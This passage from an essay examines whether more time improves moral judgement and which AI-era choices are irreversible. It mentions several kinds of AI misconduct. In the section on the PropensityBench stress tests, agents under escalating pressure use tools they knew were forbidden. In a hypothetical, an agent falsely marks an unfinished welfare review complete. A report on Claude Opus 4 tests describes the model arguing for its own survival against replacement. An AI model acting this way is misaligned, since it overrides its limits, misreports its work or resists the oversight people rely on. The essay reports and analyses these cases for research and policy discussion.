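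The best summary is *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 731 results from 139 studies of intuition and reflection. It found that intuition favours deontological answers, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). At that ratio, if 31% of people give the deontological answer after reflection, about 35% would give it on intuition. Suter and Hertwig's hurried students gave it 52% of the time, so their small experiments probably overstated the effect.

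Even the small effect may have little to do with morality. In most of these dilemmas, "no" is the deontological answer and also means doing nothing. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* points out that people under time pressure may say "no" more often to hard questions. If so, a hurried board might reject whatever looks like the active choice. That could protect the possibly conscious workers if the board were deciding whether to launch them, but not if the launch were already scheduled and the board were deciding whether to cancel it.

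### Quick generosity

A second line of research concerns whether haste makes people selfish. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. In one, each member of a group of four got some money and could keep it or put it into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so every dollar given earned the group two dollars but returned only 50 cents to the giver. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried people gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

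However, about half of the people under time pressure in these experiments answered too late, and the original analysis left them out. Leaving them out can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half of all people are fast and give 60% of their money, while the other half are slow and give 40%, whatever their instructions. The group that has to wait gives 50% on average. If researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average is 60%, although the deadline has not changed what anyone gave.

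Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The hurried group gave 10.4 points more when the researchers excluded everyone who had missed the time limits, but 0.4 points less when they included everyone. They concluded that the results fit a selection bias and no effect of time pressure.

Counting everyone also has a weakness, because two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline, and a deadline that people ignore may not affect them much. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an experiment designed to get more people to meet the deadline, which found that time pressure did increase cooperation. The paper also notes that none of 12 earlier tests by groups unconnected with Rand's team had found this.

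Another problem, which Capraro (2019) raises in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, is that participants can usually read the instructions for as long as they like before the clock starts, so many have probably already made up their minds. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the time limit also covered the instructions, and extreme time pressure made people less cooperative. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that haste makes people either kinder or more selfish.

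### A different answer or a worse one

Even if Suter and Hertwig's result had held up everywhere, it wouldn't show whether haste made the students' moral judgement worse. A utilitarian would say it did, because the students let more people die, while a deontologist would say it made their judgement better. Nobody can decide between these views without first settling the moral question that the extra time is supposed to help with.

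Reflection does not always change people's moral judgements in the same direction. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules, whereas the standard theory predicts that reflection leads people to give rules less weight.

Some faults make a judgement worse on almost any moral view, though. A person may overlook a fact or an option, or break a rule she accepts. She may give opposite answers to the same question in different words, or wish she had chosen otherwise once she knows more. Experimenters could measure all of these without deciding which moral theory is true. Suter and Hertwig's students could not reverse their answers, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they still agreed with them. If the hurried students had wanted to change their answers much more often than the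 others, that would have been better evidence of harm than any difference in how often they said "no".

### Groups that get more time

A group would probably make the firm's decision. Hashimoto and colleagues also recorded answers after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers, which had already fallen after individual deliberation, fell further, from 43.7% to 37.0%. The discussion may have given people better reasons, or they may not have wanted to defend a killing in front of their classmates.

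A group discussing the trolley problem also has little to find out, since it is told who will die in each case. Deliberative polls are closer to the firm's situation. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing material and a few days to talk and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Any change in their answers could come from the extra time, the information or talking with other people. The polls are therefore poor tests of time alone, but a real pause would also offer all three. They still can't show that the participants moved towards the right answer, which was also the problem with the groups that reached agreement through an AI mediator.

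### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best-known case of a few extra days changing a decision with enormous moral stakes. On Tuesday 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first option he soon listed was an air strike on the missiles alone. The transcript at the JFK Library records him saying, "We're certainly going to do number one." The following Monday, he announced a naval blockade instead.

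His brother Robert, the attorney general, described the days between in a posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969). He wrote that most of the advisers felt at first that an air strike could be the only course. In the first five days, they spent the most time on a moral question, whether a very large country could launch a surprise attack on a very small one. He believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course with far greater risks.

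Some of what they gained was factual. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reported that the military chiefs thought a strike on the missile bases alone was impractical. They believed a strike would have to cover every military installation in Cuba and would eventually lead to an invasion. The limited strike that the president had favoured on the first morning was therefore hardly a real option.

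But in six days of discussion, the advisers never learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which may have been the most important fact. The political scientist Graham Allison argues in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that the Soviet commander would almost certainly have used them against an invasion. The discussion still led to a safer choice given what the advisers didn't know, because the president could start with a blockade and attack later, but could not have taken back an attack.

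The president also needed to have those six days available. George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that an American spy plane found the sites before the missiles were ready to fire. Secrecy also helped. When the Soviet foreign minister visited the White House that week, the president did not mention the missiles, partly because doing so might have given Moscow the initiative. He could take his time because Moscow did not know he was deciding anything, an advantage that firms lack when they announce their launch dates.

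Robert Kennedy is not a reliable witness to his own part in the Cuban missile crisis. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, helped put together Kennedy's memoir, which presents him as the steady leader of those who wanted a blockade. History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove...?* uses the White House recordings to argue nearly the opposite. On the first day he pressed for an invasion and rejected a blockade, and on 25 October, with the blockade in force, he wanted to reconsider bombing.

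His remark about the 24 hours has better support than his account of himself. In a December 1962 interview, the president said that he and his advisers would probably not have chosen as prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, and that the 15 or so people he consulted had often changed their views (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). Both brothers had an interest in praising the way they had reached the decision, but the recording from the first morning shows the president leaning towards a strike.

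Nobody can test how the week would have gone with a shorter deadline, and people remember this case partly because it ended well. In the same interview, the president gave the counterexample of the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, before which his advisers had been unanimous and wrong. Robert Kennedy concluded that a president needs dissent as well as time. If a group already agrees, more time may only make its members more confident.

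Under the tenfold acceleration described earlier, the six days would have been cut to about 14 hours, less than the 24 hours that both brothers thought would have led to a worse choice.

### AI agents under pressure

A firm in a hurry may leave some decisions to AI, which can think through a problem far faster than a committee. But AI systems also behave differently under pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put AI agents through 5,874 simulated tasks, pairing each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, including tight deadlines, financial pressure and a shortage of resources. The scenarios dealt with cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that copy themselves.

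Each test went roughly as follows:

1. The agent gets a job and two tools that could finish it. The instructions forbid one of them and explain what harm it would do.
2. The permitted tool fails every time, with an error message that blames a technical fault elsewhere.
3. If the agent has not used the forbidden tool, it gets up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people.
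4. The test ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

Every kind of pressure, including deadlines, made agents more likely to use the forbidden tool. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on the paper's measure of how readily a model does this, the worst result. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it too got worse under pressure. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description and the warnings about it stayed the same.

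These results are better evidence of worse judgement than the trolley experiments are, because the agents knew the rule and the reason for it and broke it anyway. They often said they knew the safety policy before violating it. Something similar could happen at the firm if it told an agent to prepare the launch of its workers but complete a welfare review first. If the review kept stalling and managers kept writing that the rival launches on Friday, the agent might mark the unfinished review as complete.

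However, the deadlines existed only in the messages and did not limit the agents' time to think, so the tests measured how agents respond to urgency rather than what happens when they have to think less. Giving such an agent more time might not help if the messages kept coming. The tests were also harsh, since an agent could finish the job only by breaking the rule. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better or worse. To find out how its own agents behave, a firm would have to test them with its own deadlines.

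### From minutes to centuries

Three weeks is about 10,000 times as long as the three minutes that Suter and Hertwig gave their students, and a century is about 1,700 times as long as three weeks. These periods also allow different kinds of deliberation. In three minutes, a person can reconsider her first reaction. In three weeks, a group can consult experts and look for options that nobody had thought of. Over a century, new generations grow up with different assumptions, and people see how earlier choices turned out. An experiment that gives people three minutes therefore provides very little evidence about the effects of having three weeks or a century, whether or not it finds an effect.

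The missile crisis is the closest match for the firm's situation, since both involve a rival and a deadline of days or weeks. It suggests that a little time can help a great deal when somebody can find out the missing facts. The air force could tell the president what a strike would involve, but no expert can tell the firm within three weeks whether its copies suffer. The firm could still use the time to look for a reversible choice, such as running a few hundred copies instead of several million.

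The earlier example, in which a long reflection raised people's chance of choosing well from 30% to 60%, is only an illustration, because none of this evidence supports a particular figure for the size of the improvement. The case for very long reflection rests mostly on slow moral changes such as the abolition of slavery.

Slavery lasted for more than two thousand years after Aristotle defended it, so time alone did not end it. Argument played a part. In the late eighteenth century hundreds of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and most of them had little to gain from ending it. But force and money also mattered a great deal. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. The United States abolished slavery only after a civil war, and the British parliament paid slave owners £20 million when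 it abolished slavery in most of the empire. Historians still disagree about whether Britain gave up a profitable system or a declining one.

One way to study whether reflection improves moral judgement would be to compare places where slavery was about equally profitable but people were freer to argue about it in some than in others. If abolition came earlier where debate was freer, that would count in favour of reflection. If it mostly followed profits and revolts, a long peaceful discussion might leave out much of what changed how people treated one another.

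The second possibility would be especially bad for the firm's workers. Enslaved people could testify, escape and rebel, which put pressure on those who preferred not to think about slavery. AI copies trained to be content and obedient would do none of these things, even if they were suffering. People could then deliberate for a very long time without anyone forcing them to face the question.

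## Which choices are irreversible and cannot wait

Nobody knows how much a longer delay would improve moral judgement, but perhaps only a few choices need one. The dispute about reflection matters most for choices that are both irreversible and urgent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers two tests for what people can leave to later, wiser AI. The first is whether the problem will arrive before AI that can help with it, and the second is whether people will lose the chance to act before then. Searching for new drugs by hand can mostly wait by both tests, because AI may soon do it much faster and the undiscovered drugs will still be there to find. A treaty between rivals cannot wait by the second test, because a state that already knows it will win has little reason to sign.

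To help with moral questions, an AI has to be good at philosophy. A system that can design a starship may be no use in deciding who should own other star systems. If Dai is right that AI's philosophical competence will lag behind its technical skill, more of these questions will come up before AI can help answer them.

The table applies the tests to five choices.

| Choice | Unsettled question | Who decides now | Deadline set by competition | What would make the result permanent | Holding measure | Can it wait? |
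|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing of digital minds | Which AI systems can people wrong, and what do they owe them? | AI firms and legislatures | The next product launch | Suffering that has already happened, and an economy built on AI labour | Limit the number of copies, save them, and put expiry dates on laws | No |
| Space claims and interstellar probes | What entitles anyone to things that nobody owns? | Governments, mostly through national laws | For the Moon, about 2028 to the mid-2030s; for the stars, none yet | Well-defended settlements, and probes that nobody can recall | Renewable limits on claims, and a temporary ban on settling other stars | The stars can, if a ban comes first |
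| Values of widely used AI | When should AI disobey, and whose morality should it follow? | A few AI developers | Each new model | AI that shapes its successors or resists change | Keep AI correctable, with several parties approving major changes | Partly |
| Military decisions | May a machine decide to kill? | Governments and armed forces | A rival's faster automated weapons | Deaths, and an army loyal to one ruler | Require human approval for lethal force | No |
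| Fixing preferences or a regime's values | May people make themselves, their children or their subjects unable to change their minds? | Parents and rulers, by ordinary means | None yet for altering brains; earlier for loyal AI | People who no longer want to change back, and AI that enforces a regime's values | Ban irreversible changes, and any changes to children | Altering brains can; loyal AI can't |

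In several of these cases people can postpone the philosophical question, but only if they agree on something more practical first.

### Digital minds

American state legislatures are legislating on the status of AI without waiting to learn whether AI systems feel anything. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that by June 2026 at least nine had passed or were considering laws that deny AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's took effect on 23 April 2026 and excludes AI from the legal definitions of "person" and "life", according to the law firm Orrick. It passed by floor votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

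Many of the sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. A Kentucky bill would also prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Rost thinks a law could address this concern and still have an expiry date, but none of the laws and bills he lists has one. He suggests that each law should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. Alternatively, a law could require a review if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had changed. In a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

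A legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost also goes too far in claiming that they close the question permanently. Their indirect effects may be harder to reverse. In 1996 the US Congress barred the federal health agency that studies injuries from using its money to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The AI laws do not restrict research money, but if officials treat the question as settled, perhaps nobody will gather the evidence that would justify repeal.

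Giving AI systems rights too early could be even harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every copy had a vote, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. That system could then vote against any repeal. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to today's leading systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They think that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even if the systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because they work in swarms.

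These are good reasons to withhold votes for now, but weaker reasons to refuse all protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for sentient systems, such as the ability to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their situation. They doubt that people will agree on which systems are conscious, so they prefer rules that do not depend on agreement.

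Anthropic has taken a small step to avoid making irreversible choices about its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, though it does not promise to act on the answers. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

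The blog post *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights a rare case of an AI company acting even partly out of concern for digital minds. Anthropic calls the promise small and cheap, which is probably why the company can keep it despite competition. But every copy of a model has the same saved weights, and a copy that had worked for a year might have memories that the weights do not contain. If those memories are what matters, the company could keep the weights and still destroy something irreplaceable.

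#### Not deciding is also a choice

It is often cautious for a law to leave the question of AI's status open, but doing so can also allow serious harm without any official decision. If the question stayed open for the firm with the possibly conscious workers, the copies would remain its property and keep working. Suppose the firm ran five million copies for ten years while a commission studied them, and there was a one in four chance that they were suffering throughout. The expected harm would be 12.5 million years of suffering.

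With 500 copies, the figure would be 1,250 years, and the commission could learn nearly as much. The firm could still launch the other copies later if the answer was reassuring. A holding measure for digital minds therefore has to limit how many of them people create, because staying undecided about their status does not protect them.

A limit also has drawbacks. If the copies felt nothing, people would lose whatever the copies could have produced, perhaps including medicines that would have saved lives. If the copies would have had good lives, those lives would not happen. So a legislature would have reason to review the limit often, and to allow more copies for medical research than for selling advertisements. But at least it could raise the limit the following year.

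### Values, weapons and minds that cannot change

AI developers are already deciding what values their systems should have, usually under pressure to release the next model. So far they can reverse these decisions. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic overhauled the "constitution" that guides its Claude models. The new version was meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. As long as a company can rewrite such a document and retrain its models, it can still change the values it chose.

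That could change if AI systems choose the values of their successors or resist attempts to change their own. There are early signs of resistance. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but misbehaved when it had no other options. These were artificial tests of an older model, and Anthropic remained able to replace it.

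MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system that is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Developers have to decide how sure the system must be before it refuses, even though no one has settled that question. A system that obeys whenever there is doubt could help with a coup, but one that refuses whenever there is doubt takes power from an elected government.

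Developers can postpone a final answer about what is valuable by keeping an AI system correctable, so that people can change its values when they know better. However, a system that accepts every correction will also accept one from a dictator, so somebody has to decide early who may correct it. Requiring several independent parties to approve major changes would be safer than letting one chief executive decide alone.

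#### Handing over military decisions

Military decisions are harder to postpone. If two drone swarms meet and only one has to wait for a person to approve each shot, the other will probably win. Each side then has a reason to stop requiring approval, even if both think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill. Philosophers disagree about whether letting the machine decide would be wrong if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier, and about who would be to blame for its mistakes.

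During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain, who wrongly believed that war had broken out, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. If history were replayed at ten times the speed, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, he would have less than an hour to persuade him. An automated weapon might leave no time to intervene. It might also reduce the risk of a launch made in panic, so automation would not make every such crisis worse.

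Besides the deaths of people killed by mistake, another permanent harm is possible, because a loyal robot army could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a dictator might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. They wrote in 2025 that countries were setting the laws and norms on autonomous weapons, and that these could affect how large drone armies later become.

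Military delegation therefore fails both tests. A workable interim measure would require human approval for lethal force, with exceptions only where waiting for approval would be fatal, such as shooting down an incoming missile. Armed forces would also need to keep enough trained people to take back control from the automated systems. The exceptions would be hard to limit, because a state that feared a surprise attack would be tempted to call almost everything self-defence.

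#### Fixing what people want

Using technology to lock in people's preferences would be the most permanent choice, because it could remove the wish to undo it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own brain to make it much harder to lose his faith, then does the same to his children. Perhaps an adult has a right to do this to himself, much as he may take a lifelong vow. But the alteration would be harder to go back on than a vow, since a monk can still leave the monastery, and the children would not have agreed to it.

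Nobody can yet fix a person's beliefs irreversibly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to come late in an intelligence explosion. They seem right that preparing for it now has limited value, beyond having a few people develop expertise. Competition may eventually matter, since a sect that fixes its members' beliefs would keep more of them than one that lets them think. But this advantage would take generations to matter unless the sect also used force, so there should be time to ban irreversible changes first.

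A regime could use AI to make its values permanent without waiting for brain technology. Religions and political systems have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and AI may let a regime copy its supporters as well. AI can also search surveillance records for dissenters. These methods could arrive before AI wise enough to advise against them, and a regime that already had them might not take the advice. They pose a danger similar to that of a loyal robot army, so they need limits just as early.

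### Claims on the Moon

For now, the competition in space is over the Moon rather than the stars. The Lowy Institute's *After Artemis II the real lunar race is just getting started* describes a race to dominate the places known to have ice. Harvard's Belfer Center says the first landing in the current American programme is planned for early 2028. NASA aims to build a nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030, while China and Russia plan a reactor-powered station by the mid-2030s, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Powering the Next Space Age*.

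People have not agreed whether things that nobody owns should go to whoever arrives first, to whoever extracts them, or equally to everyone, including people not yet born. National laws have nevertheless begun to favour whoever extracts them. The United States gave its companies the right to extract space resources in 2015. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2019, and Luxembourg has a similar law. The Stimson Center, a think tank, finds these laws hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

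Early gains in space can compound, even though a mine on the Moon would not be permanent in the way a settled galaxy might be. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still owes much of its power to that land. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. Avi Parrack, one of the guests, expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

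One reader of the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* agreed with it that whoever first starts building a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would probably dominate everyone else, unless AI had already determined the outcome. But the comments also include doubts about whether anything specific to settling the Solar System produces this advantage.

An agreement to limit claims on space resources could be signed now and take effect later, when the limits start to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. States might sign it more readily than an immediate ban on space mining, because they would not have to give anything up yet.

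### A temporary ban on interstellar probes

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while or without wide international approval. People could then use superintelligence to help them think about who should own the stars before anyone took them. The agreement itself probably can't wait, because states will find it easiest to sign while none of them can launch such a probe or knows who will be first.

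A ban would keep more choices open than a fair division would, and it would give up very few galaxies. People could still decide not to settle the galaxy, or choose which kinds of minds to send. But the ban would not preserve the balance of power within the Solar System. A state that controlled nearly all industry there could obey the ban and then dictate the terms on which it ended.

The agreement would also need to define carefully which craft it bans. ISSI's *Introduction & Bibliography* counts seven objects already on paths out of the Solar System, including the two Voyager probes. None of them could start a settlement. The ban could cover only craft that can build industry or copies of themselves, and still allow scientific missions.

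The line between scientific missions and settlement would sometimes be unclear. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use a laser to send hundreds or thousands of tiny scientific probes towards Alpha Centauri. A much larger laser built on the same principle might launch machinery for settlers.

#### Who would gain by cheating

The nearest star system is a little over four light years away, so even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would take more than eight years to get there and report back. A company seeking profits or a politician trying to win the next election would therefore have little reason to cheat. A state would be more tempted if it wanted to spread its ideology through the galaxy, or if it was losing on Earth and saw the stars as its last chance.

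How much a cheat would gain depends on speed. Suppose it launches *T* years before everyone else, who respond with faster probes. Let *v*₁ be the cheat's speed and *v*₂ the others' speed, as fractions of the speed of light. Ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, the cheat arrives first only at stars closer than

*T* × *v*₁*v*₂ / (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

light years. With a ten-year head start at half the speed of light, against rivals at 99%, it would win only the stars within about 10 light years. At 98% of the speed of light it would win those within about 970, still a small part of a galaxy 100,000 light years across. If both sides had equally fast probes, however, a head start of one day would be enough to arrive first everywhere. And if settled systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, arriving first may be all that matters.

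A state gains little by cheating while probes are still getting much faster, because later probes overtake earlier ones. It gains the most once several states can launch probes that travel at nearly the speed of light, and by then it may be too late to negotiate.

#### Seeing a breach in time

Fast probes would be hard to launch secretly with anything like today's industry. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 150 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as the world uses in two days, and inspectors could look for the power stations and lasers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion such probes, roughly one for each galaxy they think people could reach, would need less than a minute of the Sun's output. If many states had huge solar farms in space, one of them could divert the energy for a launch much less conspicuously.

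Slow craft are easier to hide. Centauri Dreams quotes the plans for a crowdfunded satellite of 100 to 200 kilograms that would leave the Solar System and be "too small to track". It would probably take more than ten thousand years to reach another star, so faster craft could overtake it. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on fast launches and self-replicating machinery instead of trying to track every amateur launch.

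Anyone enforcing the treaty would have to find a violation before the launch, because no interceptor could catch a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. A radio signal could overtake it with an order to stop, but only a probe built to obey would stop. The treaty might require every approved probe to accept such an order from several states, though a cheat would build its probe without that feature.

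#### What the Outer Space Treaty already does

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of space by occupying or using it. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do there and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. So if a ban were added to the treaty, a government could not escape it by letting a private firm launch the probe.

But the treaty lets states explore and use space without limiting how far they may go. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2024) notes that the treaty limits states' territorial expansion. A state could still keep legal control of its own machines around another star, and if those machines filled the whole system, the state would have little need to own territory there. The treaty's weapons rules leave a similar gap, since they ban weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not all military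 activity in space, as the magazine Monocle points out.

Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty deeply aspirational but think it is too weak. Even so, it has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, which suggests a clause on interstellar probes could last too. There may soon be a chance to add one. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and a United Nations working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to finish in 2028. Few people in space law are thinking about other stars, so the clause might meet little opposition.

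It would need a stricter withdrawal rule than the present treaty, which any member can quit with a year's notice. Under the present rule, a state with the fastest possible probes could announce its withdrawal, spend the year preparing and then launch legally. The other members would have the same year to persuade it not to launch, destroy its lasers or build their own.

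## Whether rivals can be held to a slower pace

A promise to develop AI more slowly requires firms and states to give up a great deal, because they already gain money and power from going fast, whereas a promise not to launch interstellar probes requires almost no sacrifice today because no state can build one. If rivals really cannot accept the losses from waiting, they will either refuse to promise to slow down or break the promise. The events of 2026 provide the first real evidence on this.

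*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, across all leading developers. Some kinds of support for it bind a firm more than others. A chief executive who says that everyone should slow down has not committed his own firm to anything. A firm that unilaterally promises to slow down can drop the promise when keeping it starts to harm the business. A law or treaty with inspectors and penalties would still bind a firm that no longer wanted to slow down.

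### June to November 2026

In June, Favaro and Clark called on Anthropic's behalf for the world to have the option of slowing down together. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the same month for mandatory tests of advanced models for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. He complained that AI advances very fast while legislation moves very slowly.

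In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown without waiting for the government.

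Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. He proposed that companies in democracies then agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

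Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was a bid to capture the regulators. Berkowitz also notes that nothing similar was happening in China.

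After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

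The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The wording would matter because a person could be "involved" by approving every shot, or by switching on a drone swarm and then leaving it unsupervised. Nothing reported from either meeting limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

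*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI, and would block models whose abilities exceeded what their safeguards could handle. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also announced what Anthropic would do without such a law.

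### What has actually slowed

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's own steps. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full use of one inside the company. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

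*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up a large part of a lead. One company has still slowed down alone, so the claim that no company can do so is too strong.

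But the rest of the world gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of how AI progress might accelerate from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans. He estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

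Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result is not independent support for Lifland's, because both come from the same model. But they give a convincing reason why the delay is so short, which is that researchers who can't use the newest AI model keep working with the previous one, and it is only slightly worse.

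If the best model available doubles researchers' speed every 120 days, a 14-day wait means they always work at the speed of two weeks earlier, about 8% slower. A 60-day wait makes them about 29% slower. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

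Other companies show less sign of slowing down. Google began releasing Gemini 4 models in quick succession a month after Hassabis endorsed the essay, though this doesn't prove that the company ignored him. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing, and Altman cited the safety work the company still had to do. The delay may relieve some pressure from investors, but it doesn't slow model development.

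METR reported in early November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding covers the period up to October, before most of Anthropic's own measures. It suggests that Anthropic's September essay had not yet slowed the company, but it can't show whether the later measures will.

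By early December, many people had called for a slower pace and one company had slowed slightly, but none of this had produced a law or treaty that made anyone slow down.

### How the proposals would work

Amodei's speed limit is the mildest of the main plans for holding rivals to a slower pace. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making AI more capable. In July, Larsen and Dean's group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes an international slowdown of about ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. MacAskill proposes that states agree on a threshold in advance and hold an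 international convention when AI crosses it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Enforcement | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Each significantly more capable model | Evaluators inside the company | The government can block models | Make many small upgrades, none of them "significant" |
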